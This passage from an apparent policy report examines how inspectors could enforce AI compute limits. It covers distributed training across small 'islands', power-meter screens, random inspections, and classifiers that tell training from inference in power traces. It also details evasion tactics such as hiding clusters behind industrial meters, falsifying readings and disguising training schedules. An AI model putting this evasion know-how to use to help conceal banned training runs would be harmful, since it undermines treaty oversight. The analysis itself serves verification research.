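| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Distributed training undermines low compute limits much more than high ones. At the draft agreement's ban level, two islands with $1.6 million of hardware could break the ban and train a model about as good as one from a single site. At 10^26 FLOP, the islands would have to perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to match a centralized run of 2.1 × 10^25, which is the amount Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

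The number of islands and the cost of hardware also depend heavily on the speed of the links. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 3,082 islands and $2.8 billion of hardware at 10 megabits per second, but only 16 islands and $13 million at a gigabit per second. A government could in theory slow everyone's internet connection, but Rahman considers that politically unacceptable. Monitoring internet traffic looks no more promising, because an island could run on less than 40 megabits per second, and the average US household connection can upload at 57.

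Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with no more than 16 islands and 16 billion parameters, so the results for thousands of islands are extrapolations. They also rest on the assumption that the evader can find tens of trillions of words of good training data. The conclusion for the smallest runs is much more reliable, since it involves only two islands.

Rahman recommends the same memory limit for unregistered clusters as MIRI's draft. The limit would cut the largest model that an island could hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and an evader would need about five times as many islands to train an equally good model. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that regulators could lower the permitted cluster size if that proved insufficient, but that tracking chips would then become harder and more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that outsiders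 could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by physical means within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

### Islands with their own meter

Parshall tests that fear against data on American buildings. He considers islands of 16 to 2,048 chips and assumes that each chip draws 1.6 kilowatts at the meter, including cooling, so an island draws between 26 kilowatts and 3.3 megawatts. He calls an island "bare" if it has its own meter and "cloaked" if it shares the meter of a larger customer, its host.

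A bare island would stand out in a home, so Parshall looks for it among businesses. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so average load alone does not narrow the search much. Load factor narrows it much further. Most businesses close at night, which gives them a load factor of around 0.5, while an island's is close to 1. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, Parshall found only six (0.8 percent) with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to check about 7,100 innocent ones. An evader could run the chips only half the time to resemble a shop, but would then need twice as many for the same work.

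Koopmanschap and Barten reach the opposite conclusion for a site with 100 H100-equivalents. They argue that its steady 100-kilowatt draw would blend in with cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that run day and night, and they think the United States has millions of these. The building survey contradicts that number, because fewer than a million commercial buildings average even 25 kilowatts.

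However, Parshall's 0.8 percent is also weak evidence, because the 796 buildings are mostly university and public buildings, with almost no factories. His building counts also leave out pumping stations and similar sites that have a meter but no building. The true number of steady loads could be several times higher. Even 30,000 would be few enough to inspect once each, so the case against bare islands looks fairly strong wherever inspectors can trust the meters.

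### Islands behind a larger customer's meter

A careful evader would hide an island's power use within the load of a host site. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice an island that draws at most a fifth of its host's average load, and that inspectors would always notice a larger one. A 16-chip island therefore needs a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and about 235,000 US sites qualify. His results imply about 21,000 possible hosts for a 128-chip island and fewer than 700 for a 2,048-chip island, which needs a host that averages more than 16 megawatts. He excludes data centers and cryptocurrency mines because a treaty would already require them to be declared.

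Sensors further up the grid would not reliably narrow these numbers. At a meter on the Caltech campus that carries about a megawatt, ordinary equipment causes daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, more than the 26-kilowatt jump when a small island switches on. At the campus's main supply, which carries about five times as much, Parshall's detector could not find an island that drew evenly on all three phases (the supply's separate wires). The remaining option is to visit hosts at random.

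Suppose that k islands sit at k different hosts out of N, and that inspectors visit m hosts without going back to any of them. Each island escapes with probability 1 − m/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − m/N)^k. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one island, inspectors have to bring that down to 0.05:

(1 − m/N)^k = 0.05, so m = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 131 islands of 16 chips if memory were no constraint. With N = 235,000 possible hosts and k = 131 islands, 0.05^(1/k) is about 0.977. Inspectors must therefore visit 2.26 percent of the hosts, which is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. When k is large, the number of visits needed, m, is close to 3N/k. An evader who doubles the number of islands therefore halves the number of visits needed, and a country with twice as many possible hosts needs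 twice as many visits.

The table gives the annual number of visits, with the number of islands in parentheses. In the last column, inspectors do not know the size of the islands, and small islands may be hidden in very large hosts.

| Size of the run | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) | 39,966 |
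| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) | 804 |

The last column is the most realistic because an evader would not disclose the size of the islands. Inspectors would have to visit nearly all of the largest hosts, in case one of them held the whole run, and also sample the far more numerous small ones. The US workplace safety regulator makes roughly 30,000 visits each year. Inspectors would need about a quarter as many for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a third more than the regulator makes for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

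The table stops at ten times the level that MIRI's draft would ban. A run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only two 16-chip islands, according to Rahman's simulation. With k = 2, the formula gives about 182,000 visits, or 91,000 a year, so inspectors would have to visit more than three quarters of all possible hosts. Random visits could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP against private evaders in the United States at a tolerable cost, but not the draft's limit.

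Parshall's 131 islands are far fewer than the 4,706 in Rahman's simulation of a run of the same size. Parshall assumes links ten times as fast, corrected the simulator's search for the best arrangement, and softened its penalty for averaging many copies. The lower number is the more cautious one for planning inspections. If a slow connection forced an evader to use 4,706 islands, inspectors would need only about 75 visits a year to find one. The memory limit would also help inspectors by raising the number of islands for a 10^26 run from 131 to 298, even with fast links, which would cut the visits from 2,649 to 1,172 a year.

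Spreading the chips across many sites also requires more people. Parshall expects each 16-chip island to need hands-on work from a technician about once a year, so 131 islands would keep one or two people busy. Electricians, internet installers and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman rates programs that reward such reports as highly effective against private evaders.

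### Between satellites and the grid

A single site with 2,048 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years on 3.3 megawatts. That is well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites start to detect data centers reliably.

Power records are most useful for a site of this size. If the site had its own meter, inspectors would look for a steady load of 3.3 megawatts, and a 2018 survey found only about 8,000 US commercial buildings that averaged at least 1 megawatt. If it drew power through a host's meter, inspectors could visit 95 percent of the possible hosts in two years by making 329 visits a year. A satellite image of the host would show a refinery or a steel mill and give no reason to suspect a cluster inside.

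The evader would need about 20,000 chips and 32 megawatts for a run of 10^27 FLOP at a single site. Parshall estimates that only around fifty US industrial sites are large enough to hide such a load. They are refineries, chemical complexes, smelters and similar plants that governments already know well.

A run that needs only a few 26-kilowatt islands would probably escape both methods, because satellites cannot identify an island that small and power records cannot single out its host.

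### When screens and visits fail

The counts in the table assume that power records expose every island that draws more than a fifth as much as its host. Parshall tested the simplest screen, which flags a meter if its monthly energy use rises by at least 20 percent and stays up for six months. He added the load of an island to the records of 804 real meters. For customers whose own load was one to five times the island's, the screen missed 17 to 26 percent of the islands. Such customers are so numerous that these misses would roughly double the number of random visits. Because the screen looks for a rise, it would also miss a cluster that was already running when the records began.

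False alarms would require visits on top of the random ones. With no island present, the screen still flagged 17 of the 804 meters. At that rate, it would flag about 26,000 of the about 1.22 million US customer accounts that average at least as much power as a 16-chip island. Parshall also tried flagging only meters whose load factor had risen, which cut the false alarms from 17 to 4 but missed 46 to 69 percent of the islands that the simpler screen had caught.

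An inspector might also visit the right building and find nothing, because the operator had moved the servers, switched them off or disguised them as ordinary ones. If only half of such visits succeeded, inspectors would need twice as many visits to catch a run with many islands. For a run at a single site, they would need 4.6 times as many, since they would have to return to every host several times. Nobody has measured the success rate. Parshall's calculation also treats each visit as independent, although an island hidden well enough to escape detection on one visit would probably escape it on the next.

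These problems compound each other. With the simple screen and visits that succeed half the time, finding a 10^26 run on 16-chip islands would take around 10,000 random visits a year, which a large inspectorate could still manage. Finding a 10^25 run on such islands would take more than 90,000.

The length of the two-year window matters less. An evader who wanted to finish the 10^26 run in six months would need about four times as many islands. Inspectors would have a quarter of the time but four times as many targets, so they would still need about 2,700 visits a year. The more serious problem is that inspectors might find an island too late. They would have a 95 percent chance of finding one within the two years but, at a steady pace of visits, a 77 percent chance of finding one in the first year. By the end of the second year, the model would be nearly complete, and the operator might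 have copied it elsewhere.

### If the government is the evader

Parshall limits his conclusion to a country whose authorities can trust their own meters. If the government itself ran the islands, it could falsify the records, and foreign inspectors could no longer rule out bare islands or small hosts. Catching the 131-island run would take about 67,000 visits a year if they had to choose at random among 5.9 million commercial buildings, the number in the United States. If the government put every island in military bases closed to inspectors, visits elsewhere would find none of them.

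Off-grid power, which Parshall leaves out of his model, would defeat the method in a similar way. Large factories that make their own electricity are a particular problem because the utility's meter shows only what they buy. About half of the fifty or so US sites that could hide a 32-megawatt cluster generate their own power. Parshall notes that these plants also report their generation and sell surplus power through meters, so a cluster would leave traces in those records. The records would help a foreign inspector only if the country's government left them intact.

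The building data would be less of an obstacle, since a treaty could require each state to survey its own buildings. Until then, nobody knows how many possible hosts China has, for example. It could have many more than the United States, because it has more heavy industry.

A rival state would also have to admit the inspectors. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year at nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022, a precedent that Rahman cites for AI treaties. The smallest number in the table is more than four times that. Inspectors making 18 random visits a year for two years would have about a 2 percent chance of finding any of 131 islands among 235,000 hosts, and about a 5 percent chance of finding a single 3.3-megawatt island among fewer than 700 hosts. With so few visits, they would do better to inspect sites that other intelligence had already made suspicious.

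Under Parshall's rule, a rational evader cheats if the chance of being caught is less than gain / (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 percent chance is enough to deter cheating. A government that valued a secret model at 19 times the penalty would cheat unless the chance was at least 95 percent. A 2 percent chance would deter only a government that expected the penalty to be at least 49 times the gain.

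## Whether a power meter can tell training from other work

A declared data center's total power draw is weak evidence of a violation, because training and inference can both use a site's full power. Changes in the draw over time are more informative, because a large training run makes it rise and fall about once a second and inference usually does not. Three studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier could recognize training from patterns in power draw or other chip readings. The methods in all three worked well on ordinary training and less well on training disguised in the ways hardest to detect, but none of the studies measured a whole data center.

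### Why training makes the power pulse

In an ordinary training run, the chips pause after each batch of data, or step, to combine their corrections to the model, and none can continue until the exchange is finished. Chips use much more power when computing than when waiting for the network, so power use rises and falls with every step. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that because the chips all wait at the same time, the swings from thousands of chips add up instead of averaging out.

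*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) states that the combined power swing of N jobs grows in proportion to N if they move together, but only with the square root of N if their timing is independent. The same rule applies to chips. If 100,000 chips each swing by 300 watts, their total power swings by 30 megawatts when they are in sync, but by only about 95 kilowatts when their timing is independent.

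*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, contains a power trace from a large production run on H100 servers. Most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or between one cycle every five seconds and three every second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the computing phase at 55 to 80 percent of each cycle.

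Estimates of the dips' depth differ. Large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), whereas Ko and Zhu assume a drop of about 30 percent in their model. Software that lets chips keep computing while they exchange data makes the dips shallower, which probably explains part of the difference.

Inference has no such common rhythm, because each group of chips serves its own stream of requests, which arrive at irregular times. The software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

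*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) recorded power ten times a second during both training and answering requests, on servers with four H100s each. When a language model was fine-tuned (trained further on new data), the power fluctuated in a way that fits the alternation of computing and communication in training. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, from 2 to 16, as expected if the servers' power rises and falls together. Some of that variation came from slower phases that all servers share, such as loading the model. A server answering a steady stream of requests leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, with sudden drops.

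### Swings that reach the power plant

Grid operators worry about the power swings because they can match the natural frequencies of power equipment and cause oscillations to build up. According to Choukse and colleagues, long transmission lines can resonate below 1 hertz, neighboring generators between about 1 and 2.5 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 hertz upward. Prolonged resonance can wear out or break the shafts.

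In January 2019, a swing of about 200 megawatts at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that lasted until its operators took the unit offline. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a large training job could be much bigger than 200 megawatts. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025), a set of slides on the Texas grid operator's website, warns that an unsmoothed training load might damage nearby generators and turbines. NVIDIA says power plants need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

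Some utilities limit how fast a data center's power draw may change and how much it may oscillate at certain frequencies, such as 0.1 to 20 hertz. These limits are good evidence that the rhythm of training can be detected from outside the building, but they also give honest operators a reason to remove that rhythm.

### Measuring at the chip

The three studies put their sensors in different places and looked for different patterns.

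| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of measurement | power cable of one chip | sensors inside each chip | power supply of the whole site |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 20 (2 are enough) |
| Evidence | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | simulated power draw |
| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | at least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
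| Hardest disguises | 48–88% detected | 43–87% detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |
| Main practical problem | a probe at every chip | operator could falsify the readings | no test on real equipment |

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200, a close relative of the H100. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models in training and inference and of 25 other workloads, such as sorting and image filtering. Their classifier, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, labeled each recording as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. Labeling everything as training would have been right 55 percent of the time.

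The probe cannot register changes slower than 34 hertz, so it misses the once-a-second pulse. The method mainly detects the optimizer update, which ends each training step and never occurs in inference. During the update, the chip applies corrections to the model's parameters. This mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power and the fine structure of the current changes. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when the sampling rate was cut from ten million readings a second to 38,000.

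The 97 percent figure may be too high for real inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only while the chip was processing prompts, not while it was generating answers word by word, which is a large part of a chatbot's work. Nobody knows how often the classifier would mistake answer generation for training. The probe also has to sit next to the chip, so a site with 100,000 chips might need a probe for each.

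In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors already built into NVIDIA chips, so they needed no extra hardware. Once a second, they read nine values, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. That is too slow to track the pulses in power that training produces, but the combined readings still distinguish training from other work. Training on several chips, for example, produces characteristic traffic between them. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. At a compliant site with 100,000 chips, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment, so a verifier would have to look for chips that were flagged repeatedly.

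Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and some disguises escaped it up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of those it had not seen. When the training used several chips, its detection rate was at least 99.6 percent, even with unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because treaties mainly concern large runs, but the biggest test used only eight chips.

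Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will be the hardest thing to disguise, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. But a power meter doesn't measure the amount of text, so an operator could attribute the extra energy to extra customers. A verifier would need some other record to check that claim.

A more serious problem is that the operator's own software reads the sensors, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume chips with tamper-resistant sensors, signed readings and protected monitoring software. Without these features, a verifier could use the method to check a cloud company's customers, who do not control the machines, but could not rely on it to check a government that does.

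### Following the rhythm at the site's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the meter on the power supply of the whole site, where inspectors could most easily protect it. They had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated its readings using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. In the simulation, one large job has 90 percent of the site's peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The verifier has to decide whether the large job is training or inference.

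The pulse from a training run can drift in frequency because every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A simple test that looks for a strong pulse at one fixed frequency then misses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and gravitational-wave research, where scientists also look for faint signals that drift.

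The method first cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other.

The method then turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. It compares the fluctuation at each frequency with the median of all 23 in the same frame:

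contrast = ln(strength at this frequency ÷ median strength in this frame)

A contrast of 0 is typical for the frame, and a contrast of 3 means the fluctuation is about 20 times as strong as the median. A general rise in activity strengthens the fluctuations at all frequencies together, so the contrast does not change.

Next comes the search for a path through the map, with one frequency per frame. A good path stays on high contrasts and changes frequency only slowly, as a real training run would. Its score is

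score = (sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Here is an invented piece of a contrast map, with three frames and three neighboring frequencies.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

A path that stays at 0.9375 hertz has a total of 3.9, and one that stays at 1 hertz has a total of 6.4. The best path starts at 0.9375 hertz and moves up one step after the first frame. Its total is 9.0, and subtracting a penalty of 1 for the move leaves 8.0, or about 2.7 per frame.

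With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by working through the frames in order. At each frame, it keeps only the best path to each frequency, because a worse path to the same point can't be part of the best path overall. Each new frame therefore requires only a few hundred comparisons.

The algorithm returns a best path even through pure noise, so the last stage counts a recording as training only if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Kimpson and colleagues ran the method on simulated sites where the large job was inference and chose the score that only 1 percent of those sites exceeded, about 0.91. In one of their examples, inference scored 0.73.

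The tracker detected every undisguised run when the frequency drifted moderately, and 96 percent when it drifted across most of the search range. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with a perfectly steady frequency, but only 59 percent when the frequency drifted slightly and 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

These results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages the power over no more than half a second for each reading. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second is just as harmful, because that covers about one whole cycle and the rise and fall in power cancel out. Many meters also filter out rapid changes before taking a reading, and such a meter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

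Smart meters that record hourly use could not reveal the pulse. Even Meta's own monitoring at a 150-megawatt AI site reads its equipment only once every one to three seconds (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*). Inspectors would therefore have to bring their own meters, but meters that take a few readings a second are not unusual.

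### What it costs to hide from the meter

Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training on their H200 in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested their classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which mixed a little training into mostly inference. An extra rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent. But they wrote that rule to catch this disguise, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the detector would work on a new one.

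Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. The tracker caught at least 95 percent of five-minute recordings at 43 of them. Only one kind of disguise, which makes the training schedule highly irregular, hid more than a quarter of the recordings. One version of it hid 55 percent and another hid 73 percent.

A training run usually lasts much longer than one five-minute recording, so a verifier can combine many recordings. Each recording gets a multiplier of 1/(2√p), where p is the share of inference recordings that score at least as high. A score that only 1 percent of inference recordings reach has a multiplier of 5, while an average score has one of about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the product of all the multipliers exceeds 1,000. At a compliant site, the product tends to shrink as recordings are added. Two recordings in a row that score higher than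 all 5,000 reference recordings are enough to trigger the alarm, so an obvious training run can set it off within ten minutes.

This test raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days of inference. If a verifier restarted the test every day at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 36 false alarms a year.

The table shows how well the test did against the two irregular schedules and how much extra computation an operator needs to get an equally good model.

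| Share of recordings hidden | Runs detected in 1 hour | In 6 hours | In 24 hours | Extra computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The disguise with less overhead is thus also the more effective one. It evades detection in 13 percent of day-long runs, and in nearly all of these the test would never raise an alarm, however long the verifier watched. A variant of the tracker that adds up all possible paths instead of choosing the best one detected this disguise in 36 percent of recordings, up from 28 percent.

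An irregular schedule requires extra computation because it uses the data less efficiently, although it keeps the chips fully busy. Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra computation on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models. Careful tuning reduced it from 93 percent to 81 percent, and a more experienced operator might reduce it further.

Whether having to run for about twice as long would deter anyone depends on the size of the site. On 100,000 H100s, the disguise that adds less computing time would stretch a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft agreement from about three hours to five and a half, and roughly a quarter of such runs would finish before the alarm. On 10,000 chips, the disguised run would take more than two days, which gives the verifier more time, but about one run in eight would still escape detection.

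### Harmless loads that pulse like training

The tracker detects a rhythm that work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that were not training, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, inference requests that arrived in regular waves, and a power controller that switched back and forth. They used three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, and each one mislabeled at least 97 percent of the recordings of every load as training.

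Such loads exist in real data centers. An A100, an older NVIDIA chip, pulses at about 0.3 to 0.45 hertz because of its own power management. These pulses should matter less at a large site, because the chips' controllers aren't synchronized. Some kinds of inference are more worrying. An operator processing documents in bulk may run all its chips in sync, and some companies dedicate groups of servers to processing prompts, which can also produce a regular cycle. With workloads like these, a compliant operator might trigger an alarm every day.

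A verifier could list the rhythms in power draw known to be harmless at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But inspectors would need access to the site to compile the list, and the verifier would miss any training that had a listed rhythm. Taking more readings per second would not solve the problem either, because no analysis of power can distinguish two jobs that draw it in exactly the same way.

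Most treaty proposals, including MIRI's draft, also permit some training, and its power draw pulses too. Inspectors cannot use the tracker to distinguish a permitted run from a banned one without some measure of how much computation each used. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for its job records and re-run a sample of the jobs, as Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025.

### Smoothing as ordinary practice

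An operator may remove the pulses from a training run's power draw for reasons other than concealment. Ardestani and colleagues describe how Meta did this at its 150-megawatt site, which has 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. A small program on every chip performs meaningless calculations whenever the real work pauses, drawing up to 800 watts. With the program on, the pulses of a training run that spanned the site disappeared from Meta's power graph, and training slowed by less than 3 percent.

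Choukse and colleagues compare three ways of smoothing the load. The first is their own program, which runs meaningless calculations. It slowed training by less than 5 percent but kept ordinary processors busy monitoring the chips. The second is built into NVIDIA's GB200, which can hold its power above a set floor and limit how fast it rises or falls. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. The third is energy storage in the racks, which charges during dips and discharges during peaks. It wastes little energy but requires extra equipment. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with smoothing on the chips, and *EasyRider* proposes smoothing hardware for the racks.

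These overheads are far below the 93 percent that Kimpson and colleagues found for the best irregular schedule. They concluded that hiding training from the meter adds a large overhead, but they did not model a system that flattens the load completely. A data center operator that installed one could hide the pulse with little overhead and truthfully say that the grid operator wanted the system.

Meta's kind of smoothing might not defeat the tracker. The tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame, so it may find a rhythm too faint to see in a graph. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a disguise that fills in the dips, and the tracker still detected every run at every setting they tried. The floor in the GB200 also allows swings of at least 20 percent of a chip's rated power. Nobody has published a test of the tracker on a power trace from a smoothed site.

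A verifier can counter energy storage by moving the meter to the chips' side of the batteries, where the load still pulses. A meter on the batteries would also work, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs a meter in every rack instead of one for the site. Moving the meter does not help against meaningless calculations, because they run on the same chips as the training. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's might distinguish these calculations from real work, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

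A treaty could require data centers to turn power smoothing off while inspectors take measurements. At a large site, that could bring back the power swings that worry the grid operator, so inspectors would probably have to agree with the utility on short test periods. But a data center operator that knew the schedule could pause a secret training run during the tests.

### Training out of step

These detection methods all depend on chips working in lockstep. Choukse and colleagues urge AI developers to look for less synchronized training methods because they would put less strain on the grid. So far, such methods have tended to learn less reliably, so most large runs are still synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues excluded fully asynchronous training from their main tests. In a side experiment with a run whose timing drifted and slipped, two classifiers detected 47 and 59 percent of recordings,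 and a third, based on the shape of the power trace, detected all of them.

The DiLoCo method, in which separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, weakens the pulse in a different way. Each group still works in steps, but the groups' steps don't need to be synchronized. If a site ran 100 equal groups with independent timing, the combined power swing would be about a tenth of what it is when they are synchronized. A single group at a separate site with its own meter would still pulse clearly. If a small group were behind a factory's meter, its pulse would have to stand out against the power use of the factory's machinery, and no one has tested whether it would.

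When several sites do train in lockstep, the grid itself may reveal it. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the readings that grid operators already collect from substations about once a second. They calculate how much of the variation at several substations follows one common pattern. If N substations vary equally and each pair has the same correlation ρ, this share is

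share = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

The share of the variation in power draw that a single pattern can explain is one third for three unrelated substations, and it rises to 87 percent when the correlation between them is 0.8. The same calculation shows which substations follow that pattern.

Readings taken once a second are too slow to capture a one-second pulse, so the method looks for power swings lasting 10 to 30 seconds that the sites share. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it only on a simulated grid with three AI data centers. They designed it to protect the grid, but a verifier could also use it to detect when sites declared as independent are working on the same job. Sites that exchange results only occasionally might not show a shared pattern.

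### The missing test at a real site

Public measurements come from either small systems or short extracts from large runs. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Vercellino and colleagues used up to 64 and relied on the machines' internal sensors rather than an outside meter. Choukse and colleagues published a trace from a very large run, but it covers only a few minutes and shows relative power, not megawatts. Ko and Zhu could compare their model only loosely with real data centers because companies keep detailed records secret.

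Small tests can't replace a large one, because the pulse comes mainly from communication between chips. When Kimpson and colleagues ran training on a single A100, the rhythm changed the chip's power draw by only about 0.4 percent. Their simulation assumes a much larger swing at a large site, and the production trace supports that assumption. Their model of inference has weaker support, because they chose the size of its fluctuations themselves and have not compared the model with recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the threshold of 0.91 would produce a false alarm rate above 1 percent.

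Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an outside meter, but they do not yet have the equipment. A company with a large data center could run a much more useful experiment by attaching a fast meter to the site's supply for several weeks, with smoothing on and off, and giving researchers the recordings without revealing which jobs were running. Recordings of ordinary inference would be the most valuable, because they would show how often the tracker wrongly flags an honest operator.

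## How much undeclared computing a power meter can rule out

MIRI's draft agreement sets its limits in FLOP, so a verifier who recognizes training at a declared site still needs to know how much of it took place. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested estimating this from the energy supplied to the data center. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how far a verifier could rely on such an estimate if the operator were trying to cheat. In the paper's setup, the operator declares a job and the verifier reads the total energy from a meter. On the one type of chip tested, the operator could run a great deal of extra computing without making that total look suspicious, unless the verifier knew much more than the total.

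### Why the same energy can buy different amounts of computing

A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and the amount of switching per operation depends on what the chip is calculating. The number format has the largest effect. A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits (binary digits), and shorter numbers need smaller circuits. Kimpson and colleagues tested five formats on an NVIDIA A100 by multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in an AI model. With everything else held constant, the format that used the most energy typically used 13.5 times as much per operation as the one that used the least.

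The numbers a chip processes also affect its energy use. When a chip repeatedly multiplies zeros, hardly any bits change, whereas random numbers flip about half of them each time. This changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already found that an A100's power draw varied by up to 67 percent when only the values in the matrices changed. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip ran only 4 percent slower on the values that drew more power, so a job's speed is a poor guide to its energy use.

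Clock speed also affects the energy per operation, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy used each time a transistor switches grows with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not fix the clock on the cluster they used, but they estimate that voltage changes of 10 percent either way would alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. The operator chooses the format, the data and the clock speed, and the meter does not reveal these choices.

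### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The model behind the calculation is a straight line:

P = rF + P₀

A chip's power draw is P = P₀ + rF, where P₀ is the overhead (the power the chip draws whether or not it computes), r is the energy per operation, and F is the number of operations per second. If a chip draws 300 watts above its overhead, it could be doing 137 trillion operations per second at 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 273 trillion at 1.10 picojoules.

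The verifier raises an alarm only if the energy total is higher than the declared job could honestly have required. An operator with something to hide therefore runs the declared job as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low and spends the savings on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues use β (beta) for the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out. They express it as a multiple of what the chip could do if it ran at top speed in the declared format the whole time. β is the smaller of two limits:

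energy limit = (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max) ÷ r_hidden

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | declared work as a share of the chip's capacity | chosen by the operator |
| r_high, r_low | highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_hidden | lowest extra energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
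| ΔP₀ | gap between the highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 watts |
| F_max | top speed in the declared 16-bit format | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | top speed in the hidden format ÷ F_max | 2 (hidden work uses 8-bit numbers) |

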